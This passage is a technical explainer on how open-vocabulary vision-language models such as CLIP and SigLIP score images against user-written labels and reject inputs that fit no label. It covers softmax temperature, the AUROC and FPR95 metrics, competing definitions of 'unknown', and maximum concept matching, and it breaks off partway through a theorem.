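# Rejecting unknown classes with vision-language and open-vocabulary models

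## How a model classifies images against text labels

A vision-language model is a neural network that learns from images and text together. Many of these models can sort photographs into categories that users name in ordinary words when they run the model, so researchers call them open-vocabulary models. A user who enters the labels "dog" and "bird" will eventually supply a photograph that shows neither, and an unmodified model will still label it "dog" or "bird". Research on rejection looks for ways to let the model indicate that no label fits.

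The label list is the finite set of text labels that a user gives the model for a task. A known class is a class named on that list, and an unknown input is one that no label on the list correctly describes. Papers mostly call these in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD). What should count as unknown is less obvious when a user writes the list than when a training set determines the known classes.

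Before open-vocabulary models, developers chose the categories before training. They collected labelled photographs of, say, 1,000 kinds of object and trained a network with 1,000 outputs, which could name only those kinds. Labelling was expensive. ImageNet, one of the largest such collections, took more than 25,000 workers to label 14 million images, according to *CLIP*, the web page on which OpenAI announced its model of that name. Any new task required new images and more training.

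### Learning from captions

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) learns from captions instead. Its paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), reports a training set of 400 million images, each paired with text that accompanied it on the internet. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI's researchers looked for text that matched any of roughly 500,000 search queries and took at most 20,000 pairs per query to cover a broad range of subjects. OpenAI did not release the collection. Most public reproductions of CLIP use open datasets from the LAION family, one of which holds 5.85 billion pairs.

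The model has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder, which turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. These lists are called embeddings, and in two common versions of CLIP they have 512 or 768 entries. Each embedding can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. The match between an image and a text is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, called cosine similarity. It equals the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

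Training takes the pairs in batches. For a batch of N pairs, the model computes the similarity of every image to every text, which gives an N by N grid. The cells on the diagonal are true pairs and the rest are mismatches. Training adjusts both encoders so that each image is most similar to its own text, and each text to its own image. The method is called contrastive because it compares matches with mismatches. OpenAI set the number of candidate texts at 32,768, so a full grid has over a billion cells. OpenAI had also tried training a model to produce the caption itself, and found the contrastive task four to ten times as efficient for learning to classify ImageNet photographs.

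Later models keep the two encoders and change other parts. SigLIP replaces CLIP's training loss, which compares each pair with all the others in the batch, with a sigmoid loss that classifies each pair separately as matching or not. *Improving Visual Recommendation on E-commerce Platforms Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes this as a fix for CLIP's heavy reliance on mismatched pairs in a batch. *SigLIP 2* (2025) adds multilingual data and more training objectives, and reports significantly better classification. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports higher scores than every other contrastive model, including SigLIP 2.

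Mismatched image-text pairs still seem to matter for classification. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) presents a model that trains without any, and on a large dataset it trails CLIP and SigLIP with an identical image network. On a smaller dataset, with batches of 2,048, the three perform about equally well. Classifying an image against a list of labels is like matching it to a caption in a very short batch. The paper's explanation for the gap is that this task rewards the same skill that contrastive training optimises, which is telling the matching text from texts that do not match.

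### From captions to labels

To classify a photograph, the system puts each label into a sentence, usually with the prompt template "A photo of a {label}.", so "dog" becomes "A photo of a dog." The text encoder turns each sentence into an embedding, and the image encoder turns the photograph into another. The system returns the label whose sentence embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph's embedding. Adding a class requires one more pass through the text encoder and no training.

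The template makes a label look more like the text the model learned from, since captions on the web are rarely a single word. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the template raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points over the bare label. OpenAI warned that results can depend on wording and that finding a good phrase sometimes takes trial and error.

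CLIP, with its best prompts, reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, about level with the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images. *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (2025) quotes a reported accuracy of 84.5% for large SigLIP models. It also describes a mistake by a smaller SigLIP model, which placed an ImageNet picture of an American chameleon closer to the words "African chameleon" than to its own label. Labels with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, which also makes some unknown inputs hard to reject.

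Researchers call this zero-shot classification. In the work on rejection, "zero-shot" means that nobody trains the model on images of the known classes for the task. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) uses the word this way for a method that needs only the class names and a pretrained model. The model may already have seen the classes in pretraining, since 400 million captioned images will have included many dogs. Zero-shot learning also has an older, stricter meaning, which *Towards Open Vocabulary Learning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines as recognising classes that had no annotations in the training data.

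### Softmax and temperature

Cosine similarities are awkward to interpret directly, because the values for different labels often lie close together. The usual next step is the softmax, a function that turns any set of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. For label i with similarity sᵢ, the share is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / τ)

where the sum runs over every label on the list and τ is the temperature. Recent work such as *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) still uses this formula unchanged.

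Suppose a photograph of a dog has similarities of 0.28, 0.24 and 0.20 with the prompts for "dog", "cat" and "bird". The shares depend heavily on the temperature:

| Label | Similarity | τ = 1 | τ = 0.07 | τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.28 | 34.7% | 53.1% | 98.2% |
| cat | 0.24 | 33.3% | 30.0% | 1.8% |
| bird | 0.20 | 32.0% | 16.9% | 0.03% |

A lower temperature exaggerates the differences between labels. CLIP learns its temperature during training, starting from 0.07, with a floor of 0.01. The order of the labels is the same in every column, so temperature doesn't change which label ranks first. It does affect any rule that rejects images based on the percentages, since the same photograph and label match at 98.2% at one temperature and 34.7% at another.

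If a model is given a photograph of a tree and only the labels "dog" and "bird", neither label fits, but the similarities will not be exactly equal. If they are 0.18 for "dog" and 0.20 for "bird", then at a temperature of 0.01 the softmax gives "bird" 88%, because the probabilities of the two labels must add up to 1. The result doesn't depend on how good the match is overall. Similarities of 0.28 and 0.30 would give the same 88%, because adding the same amount to every similarity cancels out of the fraction. Assigning one of the listed labels to an unknown input is called an open-set error. Ming and colleagues illustrate this with a tree that CLIP labels as a bird.

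Because the scores for all the labels add up to a fixed total, changing the list can change the answer for an image. OpenAI tested CLIP on photographs of faces, using a list of racial categories and a few offensive labels such as "criminal" and "animal". The model assigned offensive labels to about 32.3% of the images of people aged 20 or under. When the researchers added the label "child" and kept the same model and photographs, the figure fell to about 8.7%.

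SigLIP's sigmoid gives each label a separate value between 0 and 1. These values need not sum to 1, so they can all be low for the tree. But a system that always returns the label with the highest value will still answer "bird", so the sigmoid alone is not enough to reject the image.

### Open-set recognition, scores and thresholds

Computer vision researchers faced this problem well before CLIP, in classifiers with fixed training classes. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the first formal statement of it. In a closed-set test, every class that appears was also in the training data. In an open-set test, new classes also appear, and the classifier must either name a known class or label the input as unknown. Scheirer and colleagues pointed out that a linear classifier trained to separate dogs from other animals divides the space of possible inputs in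 two and assigns everything on one side to "dog", including a raccoon that lies far from any dog in the training data. They called the danger of labelling such remote regions "open space risk". CLIP with two labels also divides its embedding space in two, and the text embeddings determine the boundary.

The common remedy is to add a rejection score and a threshold. The score is computed for each input and should be high for known classes and low for unknown inputs. The system gives inputs that score above the threshold their most likely label and rejects the others. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed using the largest softmax probability as the score, which requires no extra computation. Maximum concept matching, which Ming and colleagues introduced for CLIP, applies the same idea to text labels.

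The largest probability can be a useful score even when it is far too high, because it only has to put inputs in the right order. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, the largest probability averaged 91%. Genuine digits usually scored higher still, so the score separated the two groups fairly well.

Bendale and Boult (2016) objected in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* that a probability threshold rejects uncertain inputs rather than unknown ones, and that only a small fraction of unknown inputs get low probabilities. In one of their examples, a network trained on ImageNet labels a picture of rocks as a baseball. They also used artificial images, built to fool a network, that scored close to 100% for a class no person would see in them. In their experiments, thresholding helped somewhat but did not solve the problem of fooling images. *Learning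 and the Unknown*, a survey of the field, similarly argues that an unknown input need not look uncertain to the system. The disagreement is partly about which kinds of unknown input to consider. Many of Hendrycks and Gimpel's image tests used noise or pictures of quite different subjects. In one of their language tests, where the unknown text was close in style to the training text, the same probability score did little better than chance.

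The threshold is also hard to choose in practice. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) notes that developers have to set it using only the known classes, because they don't have complete information about the unknown ones.

### Measuring rejection with AUROC and FPR95

The choice of threshold trades wrong rejections of known images against wrong acceptances of unknown ones. For example, if five known images score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.55, and five unknown images score 0.75, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30, a threshold of 0.65 wrongly rejects one known image and wrongly accepts one unknown image. Raising the threshold can remove the wrong acceptance but risks more wrong rejections, and lowering it does the reverse. Researchers therefore usually report measures that do not depend on a hand-picked threshold.

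AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random known input scores higher than a random unknown one. Five known and five unknown images make 25 known-unknown pairs. The three highest-scoring known images each score higher than all five unknown images, which accounts for 15 pairs. The known image at 0.70 scores higher than four unknown images and the one at 0.55 scores higher than three, bringing the total to 22 of 25 pairs, or an AUROC of 88%. Random scores would give 50% on average, and perfect separation would give 100%.

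FPR95 is the false positive rate, where "positive" means known. It measures the share of unknown inputs that the system accepts when the threshold keeps 95% of known inputs, so a lower value is better. With only five known images, keeping at least 95% means keeping all of them, which requires lowering the threshold to 0.55. The system then accepts two of the five unknown images (0.75 and 0.60), giving an FPR95 of 40%.

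The same change can affect the two measures very differently. If the weakest known image scored 0.35 instead of 0.55, AUROC would fall from 88% to 80%, while FPR95 would rise from 40% to 80%. FPR95 depends on the lowest-scoring known images, which are often odd or blurred, while AUROC averages over every pair of known and unknown images.

The gap also appears in real results. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) tested Hendrycks and Gimpel's score on a network trained on ten classes of small images, using pictures from another dataset as the unknowns. AUROC was 95.3%, but FPR95 was 34.7%, so about a third of the unknown images were accepted as known. Their method divides the network's outputs by a high temperature before the softmax and slightly alters each image to raise its score. It cut FPR95 to 4.3%. However,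 they tuned it on 1,000 held-out images from the same unknown dataset, which a developer facing real unknowns would not have.

Both measures remain standard for CLIP-based systems; *Vision Also You Need* (2026), for example, uses them. Neither reflects whether an accepted image gets the right label. If the system accepts an image of a dog but labels it a cat, both measures count that as a success, so Ming and colleagues report classification accuracy on the known classes separately.

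## Deciding what counts as unknown when the user writes the labels

Calculating AUROC or FPR95 requires first sorting the test images into known and unknown. A photograph of a frog fits neither label in the user's list {cat, dog}, but CLIP's pretraining data almost certainly included many captioned frogs, so the frog counts as unknown only if we judge by the label list rather than the training data.

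### Definitions based on training data

Before CLIP, researchers such as Scheirer and colleagues counted a class as unknown if it was not among the training classes, and recent work on classifiers with fixed classes still does. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025), for example, labels the training images from 1 to K and gives the label K + 1, for "unknown", to every other class that appears in testing.

Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, use the same standard to measure how open a problem is:

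openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (training classes + test classes))

With 10 training classes and 20 test classes that include them, openness is 1 − √(20/30), or about 18%. If the two sets are the same, it is zero. The formula doesn't work for CLIP, because CLIP's training captions don't come from a fixed set of classes to count. It does work if the length of the label list replaces the number of training classes. The list {cat, dog}, tested on 20 classes that include cats and dogs, has an openness of about 57%, and listing all 20 brings it to zero without any training.

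Some older systems already worked in a similar way. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) describes open-set recognition as handling classes absent from training "or enrollment". Enrollment means adding an entry to a gallery that the system compares inputs with, as when an office registers its staff for face recognition. A visitor who isn't enrolled counts as unknown, even if the visitor's face was in the training data.

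Work on out-of-distribution detection starts from the distribution of the training data rather than from its classes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey from the year CLIP was released, distinguishes semantic shift, where new classes appear, from covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but the images look different, for instance because they are darker or are drawings. Most research concentrates on semantic shift. The survey also gives an alternative definition of the task as finding inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". The words "does not want to" allow a developer to exclude something the model could handle.

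### Definitions based on the label list

Ming and colleagues define the known classes as those in the classification task, whatever CLIP's pretraining data contained. For a hard test, they chose ten ImageNet classes as known and 20 others with similar meanings as unknown, so a dog might be known and a wolf unknown. CLIP may well be able to tell a wolf from a dog when a user lists both, but the wolf is unknown in this test because "wolf" is not on the list.

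*Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same conclusion in the vocabulary of open-set recognition. It argues that training on internet-scale data does not make a model open-set by default. CLIP still compares each image with a finite list of labels, which the paper calls the query set, and its answer can only be right if the true class is on that list. The closed-set assumption therefore remains, but it now applies to the label list instead of the training set.

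They classify every image twice, first with all 1,000 ImageNet labels and then with the image's own label removed. Removing the label makes a known input unknown, even though the image and the model stay the same. All six classifiers they tested, including CLIP and SigLIP, were prone to open-set errors.

In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) define out-of-distribution detection for CLIP as detecting samples that belong to none of the class texts the user provides. They argue that the older definitions no longer fit because CLIP's knowledge is so broad that whether a sample is unknown does not depend on CLIP's pretraining data or its ability to generalise. They contrast this with anomaly detection, which mostly means finding defects in manufactured goods. Its definition did not change with CLIP, since an anomaly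 was always a departure from a standard that people had set in advance.

By 2025 this view had become routine. *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (2025), another survey, describes the known data as made up of the candidate categories.

Miyai and colleagues also argue that open-set recognition has merged into out-of-distribution detection. The two fields had differed mainly in their test data. Open-set recognition researchers divided the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, while out-of-distribution detection researchers usually took the unknown images from other datasets. Papers on CLIP now use both arrangements and call both out-of-distribution detection. Miyai and colleagues counted 13 papers on out-of-distribution detection with vision-language models at leading venues up to June 2024, and none on open-set recognition. However, Miller and colleagues still used the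 older name in 2024, and *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* used it in September 2026.

### Definitions based on difficulty or error

Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *OODBench* that definitions based on categories, such as a label list, are inadequate for vision-language models. Categories in open-ended training data overlap and combine freely, and outsiders usually can't check what the data contained. They propose calling an input out-of-distribution if the model learned its content weakly. This includes objects that are marginal to the scene or look unlike typical members of their class.

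To find such cases, they scored pairs of images and class names with several contrastive models and looked for objects that the models matched poorly. The ten models they tested did notably worse on the benchmark's roughly 40,000 yes-or-no questions than on ordinary images, even though the classes were common.

Their criticism is sound against the training-class definition but weaker against a label list, which is finite and which the user can read. Their own definition measures how hard an input is, which is a poor reason to reject it. A crushed traffic cone is still a traffic cone, and a driving system with that label on its list should report it.

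Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, propose rejecting any input the model gets wrong, whatever the reason, instead of any input from outside the training distribution. They argue that nobody can say where a training distribution ends. In one of their examples, a network's accuracy falls from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the images get brighter, with no obvious boundary at any step.

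Guérin and colleagues agree with the label-based definitions about new classes. A classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog" will always be wrong about a frog, so both approaches count the frog as unknown. They differ over a dog that the model calls a cat. Guérin and colleagues want the system to reject it, while Ming and colleagues' definition treats it as a known input that the model mislabeled, which counts against accuracy. Rejecting likely mistakes is safer in many applications, but a user who sees rejections rise can no longer tell whether new kinds of object are arriving or the model is getting worse at the old ones.

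### Listed or unlisted, familiar or unfamiliar

Much of the disagreement comes from using "unknown" for two different properties. A class is unlisted if it is missing from the label list, whether or not the model could recognise it. A class or type of image is unfamiliar if the pretraining data covered it poorly, whether or not it is on the list. Together, these properties give four possible cases. The examples below assume that web captions often mention dogs and frogs but seldom mention the tayra, a relative of the weasel from Central and South America.

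| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| **Listed** | A dog, with the list {cat, dog}. Correct output: "dog" | A tayra, with the list {dog, tayra}. Correct output: "tayra" |
| **Unlisted** | A frog, with the list {cat, dog}. Correct output: rejection | A tayra, with the list {cat, dog}. Correct output: rejection |

The model should reject everything in the bottom row. Open-vocabulary models have made cases like the frog common. The model could have named the frog correctly if the user had listed "frog", so it is not unknown by the training-class standard. The tayra with the list {cat, dog} is unknown by either standard.

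With the list {dog, tayra}, the tayra is a known input, and a system that rejects it or calls it a dog has failed at recognition. Rejection is often the less harmful failure, and Guérin and colleagues would prefer it if the model would otherwise answer "dog". But the user is then wrongly told that no label fits. Better prompts or some training images might help the model recognize the tayra, whereas rejecting the frog is correct because it is not on the list.

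A practical reason to define unknown classes as those missing from the user's label list is that the list is much easier to check than the model's familiarity with a class. Familiarity is a matter of degree, and it is hard to measure when the pretraining data is private.

Geng and colleagues had earlier defined four categories, based on Donald Rumsfeld's remark about "known knowns". Their "unknown known" classes have no training images but do have some description, such as a list of attributes. A listed but unfamiliar class is close to this, since the user names something the model has rarely or never seen. Their "known unknown" classes appear in training only as negative examples. The unlisted frog resembles these in that the model has seen frogs but must not assign them any of the listed labels. However, CLIP was not trained to treat frogs as negative examples. They become negative examples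 only when a user writes a list that omits them, such as {cat, dog}, and adding "frog" to the list reverses this.

### Hard cases

Even when the list is the standard, someone has to judge whether a label correctly describes an image. The table compares the two main standards on some awkward examples. The training-data column assumes that pretraining covered all the objects well.

| Image | Label list | By training data | By label list | Left to the user |
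|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | {cat, dog} | Known | Known, as "dog" | Nothing |
| Husky | {malamute, poodle} | Known | Unknown | Whether a similar breed is close enough |
| Husky | {dog, poodle} | Known | Known, as "dog" | Whether "dog" means any dog or any dog except poodles |
| Laptop | {laptop, notebook} | Known | Known, under either label | Whether these are one class or two |
| Crane (the bird) | {crane, truck} | Known | Depends on the meaning of "crane" | Bird or machine |
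| Dog next to a frog | {cat, dog} | Known | Image known; frog unknown if each object counts | Whether to label the picture or everything in it |
| Drawing or toy of a dog | {cat, dog} | Known class, possibly a covariate shift | Drawing usually known; toy unclear | Whether depictions count |
| Portrait | {honest, dishonest} | No clear answer | No label that the image can support | Whether to use these labels at all |

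Almost every entry in the training-data column is "known", so the column is little help in deciding what to reject. Guérin and colleagues' standard would reject the inputs marked unknown in the label-list column, along with any known input that the model mislabels. Lin and colleagues might well count the toy, or a frog half-hidden in the background, as out-of-distribution regardless of the label list.

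**Granularity.** The label list can make a husky known or unknown, even if the image and model stay the same. With {malamute, poodle}, the husky is what papers call a near unknown because it closely resembles a known class, while a frog would be a far unknown. With {dog, poodle}, the husky is known because it fits "dog", but a poodle now fits both labels.

Standard benchmarks contain overlaps of this sort. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues point out in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (2024) that ImageNet has separate classes for the African elephant, the Indian elephant and the "tusker". They found that 151 of the 1,000 classes overlap, are near-synonyms, name parts of one another or mostly occur together. OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, correctly classified 73.5% of the validation images in these classes and 86.6% of the rest.

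Broad labels cause a different problem. The label "feline" makes a leopard known, but a system may still reject the leopard because the match is weak. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Recognition with Vision-Language Models*, added 820 broader labels to ImageNet and scored images against each one in two ways. The first compared the image with the broad label directly. The second compared it with all the narrowest classes under that label and took the highest score. They used mean average precision, which is high when the images that deserve a label score above those that don't. For the larger of two CLIP models, mean average precision was 33.6% with the broad labels and 72.3% with the narrow ones.

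The gap was even wider for a larger OpenCLIP model. Xu and colleagues attribute it largely to captions, which tend to use moderately specific names. They did not test rejection, but the result suggests that a user who wants the model to recognize all felines should give it labels such as "leopard" and "lion", then convert those answers back to "feline".

**Synonyms.** A laptop is a known input even if the label list has only "notebook computer", because the list names classes rather than words. Listing both terms splits the model's predictions between two names for the same class. When Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP on ImageNet's "laptop" images, it labelled 35.8% "laptop" and 44.6% "notebook", though most people would accept either. If two labels match an image equally well, neither can get a softmax probability above 50%, so a rule based on the largest probability may reject a clear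 photograph. Merging the two labels or adding their probabilities avoids this.

ImageNet has one class called "crane" for the bird and another for the machine. *On zero-shot recognition of generic objects* (2019) reports that half of ImageNet's word labels also belong to another concept in WordNet, the lexical database from which ImageNet took its classes, and that 38% of the classes share a word with another visual class. Whether a photograph of the bird counts as known depends on what the user meant by "crane", which the label text alone doesn't show.

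The model may also match a label to the wrong meaning. ImageNet uses "sorrel" for a colour of horse, but the word more commonly refers to a plant. Kisel and colleagues report that OpenCLIP classified none of the sorrel images correctly with the original label and 98% with "common sorrel horse". The dataset's makers clearly meant the class to cover these horses, so they were known inputs under either label.

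Adding context to an ambiguous word doesn't always help. *OPI at SemEval 2023 Task 1* (2023), an entry in a competition to match ambiguous words with pictures, found that CLIP sometimes chose the more common meaning even when the context pointed to the other one.

Sometimes the label text does not match the images. Kisel and colleagues found that every validation image in ImageNet's "canoe" class shows a kayak, and ImageNet has no "kayak" class. OpenCLIP's accuracy on these images rose from 48% to 100% when the label changed from "canoe" to "kayak". If a kayak is not a canoe, all of these images are unknown inputs. Only one of the validation images labelled "black-footed ferret" shows that species, and 80% show domestic ferrets. Benchmarks that use ImageNet as the known data will still count such images as known and penalise a system for rejecting them.

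If the user's labels include "dog" but not "frog", a photograph of both animals is known under the whole-image definition, because "dog" correctly describes something in it. Miller and colleagues, who also study object detectors, judge each object separately, so they count the frog as unknown. Both definitions are valid, but they suit different uses. A photo-sorting app needs one label per picture, while a camera that checks a conveyor belt for foreign objects has to detect an unknown object even when a known one is also in view.

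Kisel and colleagues estimate that 15% to 21% of ImageNet's validation images show objects from more than one class. One image labelled as a computer mouse has objects from at least 11 other classes, including a keyboard, a monitor and a printer. This affects Miller and colleagues' test of classifiers, which uses the same validation set. After they remove "mouse" from the list of classes, "computer keyboard" is still a correct answer for that image, but their method counts it as an open-set error. Their error counts are therefore probably somewhat too high, though most of the images show only one class. They acknowledge that the method assumes accurate labels.

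Miyai and colleagues describe a stricter test, full-spectrum detection, in which corrupted or restyled images of the known classes still count as known. If "dog" is a known class, a system that rejects a drawing of a dog fails the test. This standard suits an app for searching picture books, but not an animal shelter that counts dogs with a camera, where a drawing on a child's T-shirt should not be counted. Both users could write the label "dog", which does not specify whether drawings count.

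**Labels a photograph can't show.** A portrait can't show whether someone is honest, or whether they are a "criminal", a label in OpenAI's test on photographs of faces. It is safest to treat every photograph of a face as unknown for such labels, and better to remove them from the list. A rejection score won't reliably catch these cases, because CLIP can give a high score for a superficial reason. In *OPI at SemEval 2023 Task 1*, the picture that CLIP matched best with "blue mood" was the word "blue" on a blue background.

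### Whether an open vocabulary abolishes the unknown

Miller and colleagues found that performance got worse as they lengthened the list of labels, although they grant that "in theory" the problem of unknown classes disappears once the list contains every possible label. Some descriptions of the technology can make it seem that no class is really unknown, since a user can add any class at any time. For example, *Vision Generalist Model* (2025), a survey, presents open-vocabulary learning as a way to recognise categories beyond predefined labels, without frequent updates to the vocabulary.

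The argument has problems even in theory. Adding "frog" helps only if somebody does it before the frog appears, and people want rejection mainly for things they did not foresee. A list of every possible label probably could not exist either. If, as Lin and colleagues argue, concepts shade into one another and combine without limit, there is no complete set to write down. New products and newly discovered species would also keep making any list out of date.

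Even if a model could name everything correctly, a user with a fixed set of categories would still need an unknown class. Suppose an animal shelter uses the model to send cats to one building and dogs to another. The model would correctly label a frog "frog", but the shelter has only two buildings. Someone must therefore write a rule that sends "frog", "bicycle" and every other answer to a third outcome, which serves as the unknown class. Better naming makes the rejection more informative, and perhaps more accurate.

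Calling a frog "unknown" is odd when the model could name it. *Learning and the Unknown* distinguishes truly unknown inputs from those that are "not of interest", for which developers have long used a background or garbage class. By that distinction, most frogs in a cat-and-dog system are not of interest. "Unlisted" is more accurate than "unknown" and doesn't imply that the model can't recognize the input. The difference can matter to users, because a system could report that a rejected image looks like a frog and offer to add the label, but could not reliably do so for a tayra.

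Rejection is still necessary despite this objection. Without it, the model labels both the frog and the tayra "cat" or "dog", and the shelter makes the same mistake with each. The user's list sets out the distinctions the task requires. However much the model has learned about frogs, no label on that list is correct for an input outside its classes.

A list of labels alone records those needs only roughly, as the kayaks and the T-shirt drawing show. Before testing its system, the shelter would also have to write down that "dog" covers every breed, that toys and drawings don't count, and what to do when a picture shows both a dog and a frog.

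## Scoring an image by its match to the known labels

The simplest rejection scores use only the similarities between an image and the known labels, so they need no training, example images or guesses about which unknown inputs will turn up. The standard one is maximum concept matching (MCM), which Ming and colleagues introduced in 2022. Many later methods extend it, and most papers on the subject use it as a baseline.

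### Maximum concept matching

For a list of K labels, the score is the largest softmax share over the image's similarities s₁ to s_K, at temperature τ:

MCM = maxᵢ exp(sᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / τ)

CLIP usually classifies at a temperature of about 0.01, while Ming and colleagues use 1. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the best label's term makes the effect easier to see:

MCM = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−(s_best − sⱼ) / τ))

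The sum runs over the other K − 1 labels, so the score depends only on how far each of them falls below the best one.

CLIP's similarities mostly lie between 0.1 and 0.3. Suppose the list has 100 labels, and a known image has a similarity of 0.30 to its own label and 0.20 to the other 99. An unknown image has a similarity of 0.23 to its closest label and 0.20 to the rest. At a temperature of 1, the known image scores 1 / (1 + 99 × exp(−0.1)), which is about 0.0110, and the unknown image scores about 0.0103. At a temperature of 0.01, the scores are about 0.996 and 0.17.

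The lower temperature widens the gap between scores but leaves AUROC and FPR95 unchanged, because both depend only on the order of the scores, which stays the same. The tiny gap at temperature 1 mostly makes the threshold inconvenient to set. Every score lies just above 1/K, the share each label would get if all of them matched equally, so the threshold needs several decimal places and has to change with the number of labels.

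The order can change when the list contains labels with similar meanings. Suppose the known image shows a husky and two labels for similar breeds also have a similarity of 0.30, while another unknown image happens to match one label at 0.25.

| Image | Similarities | MCM at τ = 1 | MCM at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, no siblings | one at 0.30, 99 at 0.20 | 0.0110 | 0.996 |
| Known, two siblings | three at 0.30, 97 at 0.20 | 0.0110 | 0.33 |
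| Unknown | one at 0.23, 99 at 0.20 | 0.0103 | 0.17 |
| Another unknown | one at 0.25, 99 at 0.20 | 0.0105 | 0.60 |

At a temperature of 0.01, the three breeds share nearly all the probability, and the husky scores lower than an unknown image that matched its best label less well. At a temperature of 1, the three breeds barely affect the score, because they are only three of 100 labels with roughly equal weight in the sum.

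For high temperatures, replacing exp(x) with 1 + x gives a useful approximation:

MCM ≈ (1/K) × (1 + (s_best − s_average) / τ)

At high temperatures, MCM ranks images by how far the best similarity exceeds the average over the whole list. At low temperatures, the ranking depends mostly on how far it exceeds the next highest similarities. The approximation also explains why the exact temperature matters little once it is high enough, since dividing every gap by the same number doesn't change the ranking. Ming and colleagues report similar results for temperatures from 0.5 to 100. They also tried scoring images only by the gap between the best label and the second best. On ImageNet, which has many similar classes, this gave an AUROC of only 70.2%, compared with 90.8% for MCM.

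CLIP's ordinary classification probabilities probably use a temperature near 0.01, which is a poor choice when they serve as MCM rejection scores. But NegLabel, which adds negative labels to the list, works best at 0.01, according to *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (2024). The right temperature for MCM depends on the dataset, according to *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025).

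### Raw cosine, entropy and energy

The softmax is not the only way to turn a row of similarities into one score. The system could use the highest cosine similarity directly. It could use the entropy of the softmax shares, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is low when one label dominates and high when the shares are nearly equal. Or it could use the energy score, τ log Σ exp(sᵢ / τ), which adds up the evidence for all the labels. (Papers often define energy with a minus sign, so that known inputs have low energy.)

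*Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) compared these scores on the same CLIP model, with ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the known classes. The table shows the results alongside the scores of the first known and the first unknown image in the example, at a temperature of 1.

| Score | What it mainly measures at τ = 1 | Known image | Unknown image | AUROC | FPR95 |
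|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | Best similarity minus the average | 0.0110 | 0.0103 | 90.8% | 42.3% |
| Raw cosine | Best similarity | 0.30 | 0.23 | 84.2% | 67.7% |
| Entropy (low means known) | Spread of all the similarities | 4.60512 | 4.60517 | 73.8% | 77.2% |
| Energy | Average similarity | 4.8062 | 4.8055 | 36.2% | 98.7% |

Raw cosine similarity ranks images incorrectly when some of them match every label fairly well. For example, an unknown image with a best similarity of 0.27 and an average of 0.25 scores higher than a known image with a best of 0.26 and an average of 0.18. MCM ranks the known image higher because its best similarity is 0.08 above its average, compared with 0.02 for the unknown image.

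**Entropy** depends on all the labels, which is a weakness when the list is long. One label that stands out among 1,000 adds little to the overall spread of the match scores. An unknown street scene that matches vehicles moderately and fish badly can have just as much spread.

The result for **energy** is the most surprising, because energy is a strong score for ordinary classifiers. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) shows a known and an unknown image with nearly equal softmax scores, 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. An ordinary classifier's raw outputs tend to be larger for known inputs, and the softmax discards that information.

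CLIP's similarities vary much less. *Near OOD Detection for Vision-Language Prompt Learning with Contrastive Logit Score* (2024) explains that at a temperature of 1, the energy score lies between the best similarity and the best similarity plus log K. For 1,000 labels, log K is about 6.9, while the similarities differ by only 0.1 or 0.2, so the best label has almost no influence on the score. The score is therefore close to the average similarity plus a constant. An AUROC of 36.2% is worse than guessing, and reversing the order would raise it only to 63.8%. At very low temperatures, the energy score instead approaches the best raw cosine similarity.

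Ming and colleagues trace the difference to training. An ordinary classifier learns to make the correct output much larger than the others, so the softmax exaggerates a gap that is already wide and makes the classifier look certain about unknown inputs. Contrastive training leaves CLIP's similarities close together, and the softmax brings out a difference that would otherwise be hard to see. When they trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings, energy did better than the largest softmax probability, as it usually does, with an FPR95 of 35.9% against 59.9%. Energy on the trained classifier also beat MCM's 42.7%, but it needed ImageNet's labelled training images.

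### The theorem on softmax scaling

Ming and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, MCM accepts no more unknown inputs than the raw cosine. Their assumption is that an unknown input matches all the labels about equally well, apart from the best one. Formally, there is a number δ such that for every unknown input

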